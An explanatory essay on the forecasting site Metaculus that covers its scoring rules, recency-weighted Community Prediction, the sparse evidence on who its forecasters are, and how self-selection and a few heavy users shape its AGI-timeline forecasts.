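# Who forecasts on Metaculus and how representative its AI forecasts are

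## Metaculus and its AI forecasts

Metaculus is a public website where people put probabilities and dates on future events. The site combines their answers into one published forecast for each question. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin founded it with the data scientist Max Wainwright in November 2015 (EA Forum, *Metaculus*). Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of technologies such as AI. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* reported that Metaculus had about 1,300 registered participants in 2016. By September 2022 users had entered a million forecasts, and Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public aims.

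Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus. The questions cover science, technology, health and geopolitics, and the site prioritizes AI and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

Metaculus aggregates probabilities that its forecasters enter directly, so it isn't a prediction market, though people often call it one. On a market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They can earn leaderboard places, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. A trader with a large bankroll can move a market price a long way, but each Metaculus account has only one current forecast per question, however confident its owner is.

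Metaculus also differs from an opinion survey. It distinguishes the two by the kind of question, since pollsters ask how people feel, which has no right answer, whereas events eventually settle a forecasting question. A second difference matters more for judging whom the forecasts represent. A survey organisation usually names a population and draws a sample from it, so that the answers can stand for people who weren't asked. Metaculus instead lets people decide for themselves whether to join, which questions to answer and whether to come back, so those who take part may differ from those who don't. Because of this self-selection, a count of 1,900 forecasters doesn't come with a margin of error in the way a poll of 1,900 voters does.

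### From question to score

Metaculus staff write many of the site's questions, and any logged-in user can propose one, which moderators then accept, edit or leave aside. The author sets the resolution criteria, which determine the answer, and the date on which forecasting closes. The simplest questions are binary, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. For others, the answer is a number, a date or exactly one option from a list. Some questions are conditional and count only if another event happens first.

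On a binary question, the user moves a slider to a probability. On a date question, the user draws a curve over a range of dates, higher where the event seems more likely, and can usually leave some probability beyond the end of the range. Metaculus combines the users' curves and publishes the median date. A median of April 2030 means that the crowd puts half its probability before that month and half after it, even if nobody thinks April 2030 itself is especially likely.

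The main published figure is the Community Prediction, a median of users' latest forecasts that gives newer forecasts more weight. When a question opens, Metaculus hides this figure for a while so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. Leaving recency weights aside, an example in the Metaculus FAQ shows how the figure can move when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. On the first day of a five-day question, Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar enters 20%, and it drops to 60%. After the third day Bailey withdraws, and it drops to 50%. The same thing can happen, with smaller shifts, on a question with hundreds of participants.

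A forecast stays in the aggregate until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, or until it expires. By default, it expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime. This takes only days for a question about next month's inflation figure, but on an AI question that runs for eighteen years, a forecast can count for nearly two years without being updated.

Bots can forecast too, and some do it very well. A bot led the site's summer tournament in August 2026, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default. For certain projects it also pays Pro Forecasters, selected for a strong record and clear written reasoning, but anyone can forecast on the public AI questions.

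Once the outcome is known, site administrators resolve the question. They can also declare it ambiguous, if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it, if the facts are clear but the question was faulty. They annulled a question about when a fusion reactor would "reach ignition" because its author hadn't clearly defined ignition. Forecasters receive no scores for ambiguous or annulled questions.

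Scores are otherwise based on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a binary question, a 50% forecast scores 0, and an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, so the scores always add up to zero. If the question in the example above resolves Yes, Alex finishes with +96, Bailey with +10 and Cedar with −106. Both versions average over time, so a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood.

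The scoring rule is "proper", meaning users do best on average by entering what they really believe. If a user thinks an event is 80% likely, entering 80% gives an expected score of 28 points (0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132). Entering 90% gives only about 21, because the penalty if the event doesn't happen grows faster than the reward if it does. However, a user who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI gets no score until the question resolves, which may be many years away.

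Researchers who compare groups of forecasters tend to use a simpler measure, the Brier score. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it, one writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, takes the gap between that number and the stated probability, squares it, and averages over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens and 70% to one that doesn't scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the first and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on the second, for an average of 0.25. Someone who answered 50% to every question would also average 0.25, so the second forecast cancelled out the benefit of the first.

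The log score penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 99.9% chance receives a log penalty 50% larger than one who gave it 99%, while their Brier scores differ by less than 0.02.

Good aggregates often have nearly the same Brier score. Until November 2024, the site also ran the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to users with better track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

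### The AI figures in circulation

Metaculus says its question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is among its most cited. AGI is AI that matches people across most mental work, though each question defines it differently. Two questions about the arrival date get most of the attention. One is about the first "weakly general" system and has easier requirements. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, adds harder ones, including robotic skill.

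The question about weakly general AI was unresolved when Metaculus listed it between July and October 2026, on a page that marks resolved questions. The superintelligence, extinction and for-profit figures below come from the same page. The 96% figure is for *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, which a user opened in 2016 (Anthony, 2016). All six questions were still open on the dates shown.

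| Question | Published figure | Forecasters | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI system | 3 September 2027 | about 1,800 | July–October 2026 |
| First general AI system | 15 April 2030 | about 1,900 | early December 2026 |
| Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 | 96% | about 2,800 | November 2025 |
| Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 28.1 months | 357 | July–October 2026 |
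| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 1% | 168 | July–October 2026 |
| Group that develops the first AGI is part of a for-profit corporation | 87% | 129 | July–October 2026 |

The crowd's forecasts are spread widely around the single dates. For the weakly general system, the middle half of the crowd's probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For the general system, in the same listing, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The last row concerns who will build the first AGI and has no date. On a separate question in that listing, the crowd put the chance of a government project at 11%.

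The third column shows that questions about when AI will arrive draw nearly two thousand people or more, while the extinction question draws 168. Each question has its own set of volunteers, so the answers needn't fit together. For example, adding 28 months to the date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in January 2030. That is ten months before the same listing's date for the first *general* system, 8 November 2030. These dates would be strange as the considered opinion of one group, but they don't prove a contradiction, because medians don't strictly add and the definitions differ.

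Writers who quote Metaculus's AI forecasts use several names for the forecasters. TechBullion's 2026 article *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* opens with the "median expert estimate", then takes its numbers from Metaculus and its "nearly 2,000 contributors". "Contributors" is accurate, but "expert" is a guess, since people needed only an account to take part. Even careful writers use "expert" inconsistently: *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that no experts exist who can tell us when to expect AGI, then goes through the forecasts of five types of expert. Metaculus itself credits its forecasts to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 2023 the technology news site The Decoder wrote of what "the Metaculus community" expected, which is the hardest name to fault because it claims the least about the forecasters.

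### Representative, independent, accurate

A crowd of forecasters can pass one of three tests and still fail another. Calling Metaculus forecasters experts suggests that they resemble people who know the field. Calling a forecast the "wisdom of the crowd" suggests that it combines many separate judgments whose errors cancelled out. Anyone who plans around a forecast date is trusting it to be about right.

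Suppose a town wants to know in which month its new bridge will open. The council picks 500 residents at random, and they closely match the town in age, income and opinions. Nearly all of them have read the same newspaper story, which said June, and their median answer is June. The group is representative of the town, but its members are hardly independent, and the council has learned little more than the reporter could have told it. The council then asks nine engineers from nine different firms, each of whom has inspected the site alone. They are not at all representative of the town. Their answers range from August to January, some too early and some too late, with a median of October, and the bridge opens in October. If the newspaper had been right, the residents would also have been accurate, but no more independent.

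How representative Metaculus's AI forecasts are depends on which population they are meant to represent. The people who answer AI questions on Metaculus could hold much the same views as other skilled forecasters, differ somewhat from AI researchers and differ enormously from the public. The evidence comes from surveys of Metaculus users and from studies comparing their forecasts with those of other groups.

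Forecasters' errors are not independent if they lean the same way for the same reason, and adding more forecasters who share that lean doesn't correct it. Metaculus states this condition when explaining why crowds do well, saying that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". The site encourages independence by hiding the Community Prediction at first, but discourages it by later showing the prediction to everybody, next to a comment thread in which users are meant to learn from each other. Metaculus acknowledges that a user could get decent scores just by copying the Community Prediction.

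Metaculus defends its forecasts mostly by pointing to their accuracy, which can be tested only on resolved questions. The company reports that events to which the Community Prediction gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. That record covers every subject on the site, from elections to epidemics, but it does not yet include the two questions about the date of AGI, which are unresolved.

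## What surveys and user records say about the forecasters

Very little is on record about the ages, countries, jobs and opinions of Metaculus forecasters, which would help in judging whether they resemble some wider population. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, analysed forecasts from one of the site's COVID-19 tournaments and reported that the platform "does not collect demographic data on the forecasters". Orr also could not get a summary of the participants' past accuracy.

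### The surveys

In March 2023, Metaculus invited people to take its "first user survey in nearly three years". A staff member posted the invitation on the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. Anyone who had read analyses or looked at forecasts on Metaculus could answer, even if they had never made a forecast. Metaculus presumably advertised the survey on its own site too, but the forum posts probably brought in extra answers from people interested in AI safety and effective altruism.

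The public summary, *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 2023), came out on 27 April 2023 and lists a few takeaways, all about the product. Metaculus was developing multiple-choice questions and a new achievement system, which users had requested. Forecasters loved pairs of conditional questions, and there would be more questions that resolve quickly. The summary doesn't give the number of respondents or their age, sex, country, education, occupation or motives. It links to a file of results, but no demographic figures from that file appear to be in circulation.

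"Nearly three years" implies an earlier survey in about 2020, whose results do not appear to be public either. The later surveys are narrower. An undated banner above Metaculus' *What percentage of the US workforce will be in computer specialist roles* invites users to share their thoughts on the Quarterly Cup, a recurring tournament, but no results appear to be public. *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* reports the results of a spring 2026 survey of people who build forecasting bots. It compares 33 features of about 42 bots with their scores and does not describe the humans behind the Community Prediction.

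Metaculus writes in its FAQ that its community is "often inspired by altruistic causes". That may well be true, but the FAQ gives no figures, and the site also offers prize money, rankings and sometimes a route to a job. Someone who forecasts to win a tournament may choose quite different questions from someone who forecasts to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

The evidence on forecasters' sex is mostly impressions. *Forecasting could use more gender diversity*, a post by a staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, reports that about 80% of applicants for one of its research jobs were men. One commenter on the post says Metaculus users share the biases of other "extremely online" communities and suspects that this partly reflects "male-heavy demographics". Nobody in the thread gives a count of Metaculus users by sex.

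Superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters in Good Judgment tournaments, are somewhat better documented. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people, collected demographics from the 500 members of the public in its study but not from the superforecasters. It instead quotes an older description of forecasters recruited by the Good Judgment Project, of whom 83% were men and 74% were US citizens, with an average age of 40. These figures may not describe Metaculus users, because the Good Judgment Project recruited its own volunteers for tournaments that were mostly about geopolitics, while Metaculus draws an international crowd with many interests.

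### Counting the forecasters

Headcounts are easier to find, but they measure different things. A registered user has an account. A forecaster has made at least one forecast, and an active forecaster has made one recently or often enough to meet the site's threshold. These counts can differ widely. INFER, an American platform that collects forecasts to inform government policy, reported more than 2,500 users and more than 900 active forecasters in its *Season Review 2022* (2022). There is no reason to expect the same ratio at Metaculus, but if it held, 15,000 registered users would mean about 5,400 active forecasters.

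Orr's 2025 paper describes Metaculus as a community of approximately 15,000 forecasters, but it cites a Metaculus page from 2022 and uses forecasts made between November 2021 and January 2022. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, give almost the same number for May 2022, but call them "registered forecasters". The 15,000 are therefore probably accounts, some of which may never have made a forecast, and the number is several years out of date.

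Far fewer people take part in any one project than have registered on the site. Metaculus advertised the mpox study's six questions on Twitter and on a mailing list that reaches all its users, and 442 people made forecasts, at most 3% of the registered total. *Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty* (Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament that Metaculus ran with the Virginia Department of Health during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. It had 129 users across 60 questions, but only about 25 to 30 on each question. The people behind a particular forecast can thus be a small and unusual part of the site's membership, although the AI arrival questions are among the exceptions.

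The number of people who have ever answered a question can exceed the number whose forecasts still count, because forecasts expire and users can withdraw them. Some accounts also belong to bots, which the rules quoted in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) explicitly allow.

The membership can change quickly, too. Metaculus (2025) reported that a single contest, run with the investment firm Bridgewater, had registered over 17,000 people from more than 100 countries, exceeding the whole site's count in 2022. Thousands of Brazilians had joined within a few days, around the launch of the first Portuguese-language tournament. Even a perfect survey from 2023 would be a poor guide to who has an account in 2026. It might still be a reasonable guide to who forecasts on AI, if the newcomers mostly came for a contest and never forecast on AI questions, but the registration figures don't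 show whether that is the case.

### Looking for experts

Metaculus users don't have to give their occupation, so nobody can look up how many AI researchers answer the AI questions. The closest evidence comes from epidemiologists, who tried several times to recruit experts in their field to the platform.

The first attempt was a 2020 project on COVID-19 vaccines, described in McAndrew's slides, *Consensus probabilistic predictions of the timing, efficacy, and safety*. The project recruited biologists and infectious-disease researchers with several years of relevant experience. It combined their forecasts with those of "trained forecasters", defined as the top 1% of about 13,000 Metaculus users by points. Eight experts took part in the first round in June, followed by seven, five and three in the next rounds. The number of trained forecasters went from nine to eight, six and back to nine.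 The groups were so small that a few busy researchers could explain the whole decline, but most of the experts stopped taking part while the Metaculus regulars kept returning.

In 2021 a second project asked for monthly forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. For *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022), the team emailed all Metaculus subscribers and also invited 16 experts who were easy to reach. To qualify as an expert, a person needed several years of experience studying or modelling infectious disease and had to have kept up with COVID-19 research. The paper reports that 68 Metaculus members made forecasts. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reports 71 for a wider set of questions from the same project. Neither paper reports how many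 of the 16 experts took part, so the share of experts in the crowd is unknown even for this project.

The mpox study had the least success recruiting experts. Its researchers personally emailed people they considered experts in modelling infectious diseases, but only one identified themselves as having forecast.

| Project | People forecasting | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines, June–October 2020 | 11–17 per round | 3–8 per round |
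| US COVID-19 cases and deaths, January–June 2021 | 68 from Metaculus | 16 invited, number taking part unknown |
| Omicron wave in Virginia, November 2021–March 2022 | 129 | unknown |
| Mpox, May–July 2022 | 442 | one known |

The mpox crowd of 442 forecasters may have included more than one expert. Other invited experts may have forecast without telling the researchers, and specialists who already used Metaculus may have joined in unprompted. The study does show that inviting experts to an open platform doesn't ensure that they take part, or that anyone will know if they do.

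Experts can be recruited to forecast. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* approached 72 infectious-disease modellers by email and through a Slack channel already used to discuss COVID-19 data, and 41 of them contributed. The project was designed around experts and sent its results directly to health agencies each week. Asking forecasters about their background isn't difficult either. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* did so, and 21 of its 90 participants described themselves as experts. However, four of the 90 were also study authors, and the authors supplied 22% of the human forecasts.

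A disease-forecasting project on another platform, Hypermind, gives the clearest example of how proven forecasters and subject experts can be almost entirely different people. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that 54% of the project's 562 participants were public-health professionals. Only five of the 132 participants whom Hypermind had already vetted as skilled forecasters were public-health professionals, compared with nearly 70% of the other participants.

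The same could be true of AI questions on Metaculus, where a forecaster might have an excellent record on elections and inflation but no background in machine learning. But AI questions may attract more specialists than outbreak questions do, because epidemiologists have little time for a forecasting website during an outbreak, while people who work on AI may find Metaculus's questions unusually interesting. These projects give a reason to doubt the label "expert", but none of them recruited AI researchers, so they don't show what share of Metaculus's AI forecasters are experts.

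### How self-selection changes a crowd

People select themselves into the AI forecasts in two steps, first by joining Metaculus and then by choosing an AI question, and their beliefs about AI can affect both. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may be more likely than someone who thinks it is a century away to seek out a site full of questions about it, and then to think the AGI question is worth an evening's research.

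Suppose that 30% of some population of 10,000 people expect AGI soon, and that they are three times as likely as the others to forecast on it. If 1% of the others take part, so do 3% of those who expect AGI soon:

| | Population | Chance of forecasting | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI soon | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| Don't expect AGI soon | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 160 |

Those who expect AGI soon are 30% of the population but 90 of the 160 forecasters, or 56%. The 1% was an arbitrary choice and makes no difference to the result. If *p* is the group's share of the population and *r* is how many times likelier its members are to take part, their share of the forecasters is

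*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*) = (0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 56%

The factor of three can come from two more modest differences. If people who expect AGI soon are twice as likely to join the site and, once they join, one and a half times as likely to pick the AGI question, they are three times as likely overall to forecast on it.

The change from 30% to 56% affects the median more than its size might suggest. If "soon" means before 2035 and each person names a single year, 70% of the population name 2035 or later, so the population's median is 2035 or later. Among the forecasters, 56% name an earlier year, so their median is before 2035, even though nobody has changed their mind or forecast dishonestly. In this example, the forecasters' median falls before 2035 once *r* passes 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

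Recruiting more forecasters the same way wouldn't help. A population of 100,000 would yield 900 early forecasters out of 1,600, still 56%. The larger crowd's forecast would vary less by chance, but it would converge on a wrong estimate of what the population thinks.

The value of three for *r* in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the real value for Metaculus. It could be one, in which case the forecasters' views would match the population's, or even below one if sceptics are especially keen to correct what they see as hype. The crowd's forecasts alone aren't enough to determine *r*, because a crowd in which 56% expect AGI soon could come from a population in which 30% do and *r* is three, or from one in which 56% do and *r* is one.

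Pollsters face a similar problem and partly correct for it by weighting. If young men are twice as common in a sample as in the country, each young man's answer counts half as much. To do this for Metaculus, an analyst would need the forecasters' ages and sexes, which aren't available. Weighting also assumes that young men who forecast on AGI think like those who don't, and their decision to forecast on it is a reason to doubt that. Even a Metaculus crowd that exactly matched a country on age, sex and education could have very different views on AI.

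A survey of forecasters adds another filter, because people also decide whether to answer it. Suppose that, of the 160 forecasters in the example, a fifth of those who expect AGI soon answer a survey, but only a tenth of the rest do. The survey will get 18 answers from the early group and 7 from the others, which puts the early group at 72%. If the response rates are reversed, it will get 9 and 14, which puts the early group at 39%. The
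second result would make the crowd look much closer to the population than it is.

Researchers can check whether respondents differ from non-respondents when they know whom they invited. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. Women made up 5.4% of the respondents and 10.0% of the non-respondents. Respondents had also spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700, compared with 4,500). The check covered only what the researchers could look up, so it couldn't show whether non-respondents expected advanced AI sooner or later than respondents did.

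Metaculus posted an open invitation to its 2023 survey on public forums, so there is no complete list of invitees to compare the respondents with. Both readers and forecasters could respond, so the results would describe the people who made the AGI forecasts only if Metaculus had asked respondents whether they had made one.

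## How much a few users do and how much they move the published number

Even a complete survey of Metaculus forecasters wouldn't show how much each of them influences a published forecast. Users have made anywhere from one forecast to thousands, but the busiest don't automatically have the most influence, because the Community Prediction uses only one forecast per account on each question. A user's influence on a question about AGI depends on how recently they answered it, regardless of how many other questions they have answered.

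### How unequal the activity is

The COVID-19 tournament that Orr analysed shows the pattern on a small scale. In it, 47 people made 471 forecasts of when the Omicron wave would peak, or about ten each. Orr then dropped the forecasts made before the wave began, which left 39 people with a mean of just over ten forecasts and a median of three. At least 20 of the 39 had therefore made three forecasts or fewer, which adds up to at most 60 of the remaining 400 or so. The other 19 people had made at least 85% of the total.

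The average number of forecasts per person differs a lot between projects. The 442 people in the mpox study by McAndrew and colleagues made 1,275 forecasts on six questions, fewer than three each. Lehmann (2023), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, examined a series of questions about whether currencies would lose value in the second half of 2022. Its 61 participants made 2,453 forecasts, about 40 each. The series was part of a larger contest with $2,500 in prizes, less than $10 per participant on average, so the money alone hardly explains the effort. Despite the frequent updates, the crowd was less accurate than a random walk, a model that takes today's exchange rate and adds random daily changes. The crowd's Brier score was 0.073 and the random walk's was 0.042 (lower is better).

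The best figures for the site as a whole come from *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026), which uses Metaculus's records of binary questions from 2015 to August 2024. Hoga and Lehmann wanted to compare each person's forecasts on questions with a scheduled answer, such as elections, with the same person's forecasts on events that could happen at any time. They therefore needed people who had forecast often on both kinds of question, and 202 people met their minimum of 40 questions and 80 forecasts for each kind.

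These 202 people had made 215,581 forecasts, an average of 1,067 each. They had spread them over an average of 278 questions and had forecast nearly four times on each. Hoga and Lehmann don't report what share of all forecasts this was, but their other figures allow an estimate. The 775 questions with a scheduled answer had an average of 202.5 forecasts, and the 798 others had 257.8:

775 × 202.5 + 798 × 257.8 ≈ 362,700

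215,581 / 362,700 ≈ 59%

So about 200 people made roughly three-fifths of the forecasts on these questions, though Lehmann counts thousands of active users on the site. The share is approximate because forecasts below 1% or above 99% may be treated differently in the two totals.

The 202 users probably made up a smaller share of the people on each question than of the forecasts. Their share of people matters more for the Community Prediction, which ignores a user's earlier forecasts once they update. The 202 made 56,081 entries, counting each person once per question. Everyone else made about 147,000 forecasts. If none of those were updates, the 202 accounted for 28% of all entries. If the others updated as often as the 202 did, the figure is 59%. The true share is probably in between, since less active people tend to update less.

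Only 2% of the heavy contributors' forecasts on scheduled questions and 3% of their forecasts on other questions were labeled "AI", compared with 39% and 23% for politics. The records also leave out the questions about the date of AGI, which are neither binary nor resolved, so they don't show how many of the 1,900 people who forecast that date are heavy contributors. The share could be lower than on an ordinary question, because a famous question attracts people who answer little else.

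Activity was similarly concentrated on PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists recorded predictions and judged the outcomes themselves. A forum analysis of its public records found that 76 of 1,846 users had each made more than 100 predictions, together making 68% of the total. A third of the users had made exactly one prediction. Updating was even more concentrated, with three people making 51% of the 9,230 updates and one of them making 34%. The analyst had no data on individual Metaculus users, so the update figures cover only PredictionBook.

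### What the scores reward

For years Metaculus ranked users by points that accumulated across questions, so a reasonably accurate user could rise by answering more questions. One user, who was in 87th place with 195 predictions, looked through the top 20 and found that 19 had made more than 1,000 and the other had made 800.

Another user, with forecasts on 1,114 questions, wrote that they had put negligible effort into most of these forecasts and had never updated them. A large number of forecasts can therefore come from someone who follows the news every day or from someone who spends a few seconds per question.

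In November 2023 Metaculus introduced the Baseline and Peer scores, with a separate ranking for each. The Peer Accuracy ranking uses a user's average score against other forecasters, so someone who researches a few questions in depth can rank well. The Baseline Accuracy ranking uses the sum of a user's scores against chance. Metaculus deliberately kept the sum from its old points system for people who forecast on many questions.

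Suppose Dana answers 60 questions, with an average Peer score of +20 and an average Baseline score of +30. Eli answers 500, with averages of +2 and +12. Dana is well ahead on Peer Accuracy, but Eli leads on Baseline Accuracy by 6,000 to 1,800. A single ranking by total Baseline points would have favored only Eli's approach.

The top 1% of users in each ranking receive gold medals, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. Metaculus also awards medals for comments and for writing questions, and it applied the new system retroactively to the site's early years. Readers soon objected that users could collect endless Baseline points by copying the Community Prediction on every question. Metaculus replied that initially hiding the prediction helped somewhat, and that it was considering a ranking based only on forecasts made before the prediction appears.

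Metaculus still rewards forecasting more in other ways. In most tournaments, accurate forecasters receive a larger share of the prize pool if they forecast more. Metaculus also uses its rankings to choose Pro Forecasters. According to Metaculus, candidates from the site need at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and good results for Peer Accuracy, Baseline Accuracy and comments, with the Peer score counting most. By contrast, the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* awards its $10,000 based on everyone's forecasts as they stand on 17 January, so contestants gain nothing in the contest by updating later.

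These incentives are weak for questions about AGI. Each accuracy ranking covers a fixed period and includes only questions that open and close within it. An AGI question that stays open for eighteen years can't count towards a two-year ranking, such as the one for 2018–2019. People who want medals have good reason to focus on shorter questions, so those who keep updating their AGI forecasts probably do it mostly out of interest in AI.

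### Removing one user at a time

An analyst who worked for Metaculus, and disclosed this as a conflict of interest, tested how much individual users change the Community Prediction. To measure each user's contribution to each resolved question, the analyst recalculated the prediction as if that user had never taken part and compared its Brier score with that of the actual prediction.

More than 90% of contributions changed the Brier score by no more than 2%, which for a score of 0.12, for example, is at most 0.0024. Contributions became smaller as more people joined a question, but even among more than 100 forecasters, one person could occasionally improve or worsen the score by 5% to 10%.

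The average contribution slightly improved the Community Prediction, but the average user slightly worsened it. This is possible because a busy user is counted hundreds of times in the first average and only once in the second. Suppose one regular answers 200 questions and improves the Brier score by 0.001 on each, while nine newcomers answer two questions each and worsen it by 0.002 on each. The score then improves by about 0.0008 on average across the 218 contributions, but worsens by 0.0017 on average across the ten users.

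Users who had forecast on at least 100 questions improved the published number on average. Their individual averages ranged from an improvement of 0.0021 to a deterioration of 0.0016. The range for all users was much wider, from an improvement of 0.075 to a deterioration of 0.15, partly because lucky and unlucky forecasts cancel out more over 100 questions than over two.

The benefit was also uneven among the heavy contributors. The analyst added up each one's effects over all questions and found that the best had lowered the Community Prediction's Brier scores by a total of 0.54, while the worst had raised them by 0.23. A few people who helped a lot raised the mean total improvement to 0.009, but the median was only 0.0003, so a typical heavy contributor had almost no measurable effect on the crowd's accuracy.

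The analyst was surprised that some of the largest effects came from people who had entered almost exactly the existing Community Prediction. Without recency weights, for example, four forecasts of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% have a median of 50%. If a fifth person copies the 50%, the median doesn't move. But when somebody later enters 65%, the median rises only to 55%, whereas it would have risen to 60% without the copied forecast. The copy keeps the median closer to its earlier value, which can help or hurt accuracy depending on whether the crowd was right.

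Extreme forecasts, however, have limited effect on a median. In the same example, a newcomer moves it no further by entering 99% than by entering 65%. One enthusiast who is certain that AGI will arrive next year can't move a probability far on their own, but could if Metaculus published a simple average.

The test shows that individual users rarely move the forecast much, but because it removes only one person at a time, it can't rule out that a group of like-minded users does. If 200 heavy contributors all expected AGI too soon for the same reason, removing any one of them would leave the other 199 in place and hardly change the forecast, even if the group as a whole had moved the date by years.

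### Top forecasters against everyone else

The same analyst also tested whether a few of the best forecasters would do better than the crowd. For each binary question, the analyst ranked the participants by an internal reputation score, which reflected their results on earlier questions. The analyst then calculated one forecast from the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people, using the Community Prediction's own method, and another from everyone else. The data included 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 with at least 200.

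A group of five top forecasters did worse on average than the rest of the crowd, however large the crowd was. Top groups of 10 to 20 sometimes did better than the rest. Larger top groups did so reliably, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On questions with more than 200, the rest of the crowd did better on average than top groups of every size.

The full crowd always did better than the crowd without its best forecasters, and nearly always better than those forecasters alone. More surprisingly, removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputation made the forecast slightly worse.

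That last result doesn't necessarily mean that bad forecasters are useful. New users started with a reputation below zero, so removing the lowest-ranked people may mostly have removed newcomers, some of them competent. The reputation score also measured skill imperfectly, because people who joined a question late tended to earn fewer points and could lose reputation as a result.

Timing probably also explains part of the crowd's advantage, because the test measured accuracy over the whole life of a question. If ten excellent forecasters answer once and leave, their forecast will be outdated a year later, while some of 200 ordinary users will have returned after reading the news. A commenter suggested this, and the analyst agreed that it was probably a sizable part of the effect. The ten might have beaten the crowd if they had worked on the question throughout, as paid Pro Forecasters do.

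The results give some reason to think that a small group of top forecasters wouldn't improve much on the crowd for the AGI dates, since those questions have far more than 200 forecasters. The extinction question has 168, which is in the range where the top 20 or 30 forecasters did better than the rest. But the analyst tested only binary questions and suspected that the results might be quite different for questions answered with a number or a date. A good record on earlier questions, few of which were about AI, may also be a poor guide to who understands AI best.

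### How the weighting works

To calculate the Community Prediction, Metaculus takes each forecaster's latest forecast and numbers them from the oldest, 1, to the newest, *N*. It then gives forecast number *k* a weight proportional to

*e*^√*k*

where *e* is about 2.718. With four forecasters, the weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4. The newest forecast has 37% of the total weight, compared with the 25% that it would have if all four counted equally.

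Suppose these forecasts, from oldest to newest, are 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%. Their ordinary median is 45%. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, pass half of their total. The total is 19.9, so half is just under 10. The first two weights add up to 6.8 and the third brings the sum to 12.5, so the Community Prediction is 60%. On a date question, Metaculus applies the same weights when it adds up the forecasters' curves.

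The weights make a much bigger difference in a large crowd. About 1,900 people have answered the question about the first general AI system. Suppose that 1,700 of their forecasts are still active. A forecast that is *j* places behind the newest has a smaller weight by a factor of

*e*^(√1700 − √(1700 − *j*)) ≈ *e*^(*j* / (2√1700)) ≈ *e*^(*j* / 82.5)

The weight therefore halves about every 82.5 × ln 2 ≈ 57 places, so the newest 57 forecasts have about half of the total weight. Adding up the exact weights gives 55. **The newest 55 of the 1,700 forecasts, or about 3%, have as much weight as the other 1,645 combined.** The oldest 1,200 together have about 0.1% of the total.

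The table repeats the calculation for smaller questions, assuming that all their forecasts are active. The first row uses the average size of five recent questions about animals and food, which the *Animal Futures tournament update* (2026) reports.

| Question | Forecasts | Newest forecasts with half the weight | Weight of the newest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent animal questions | 23 | 5 | 12% |
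| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 168 | 16 | 4.1% |
| Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 357 | 24 | 2.8% |
| First general AI system | 1,700 | 55 | 1.2% |

Statisticians measure the effect of unequal weights with an "effective sample size", the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,700 forecasts weighted this way, it is about 160, so in this sense the AGI date is based on the equivalent of about 160 equally weighted forecasts. This figure does not account for forecasters copying each other or reading the same news, which could lower it further.

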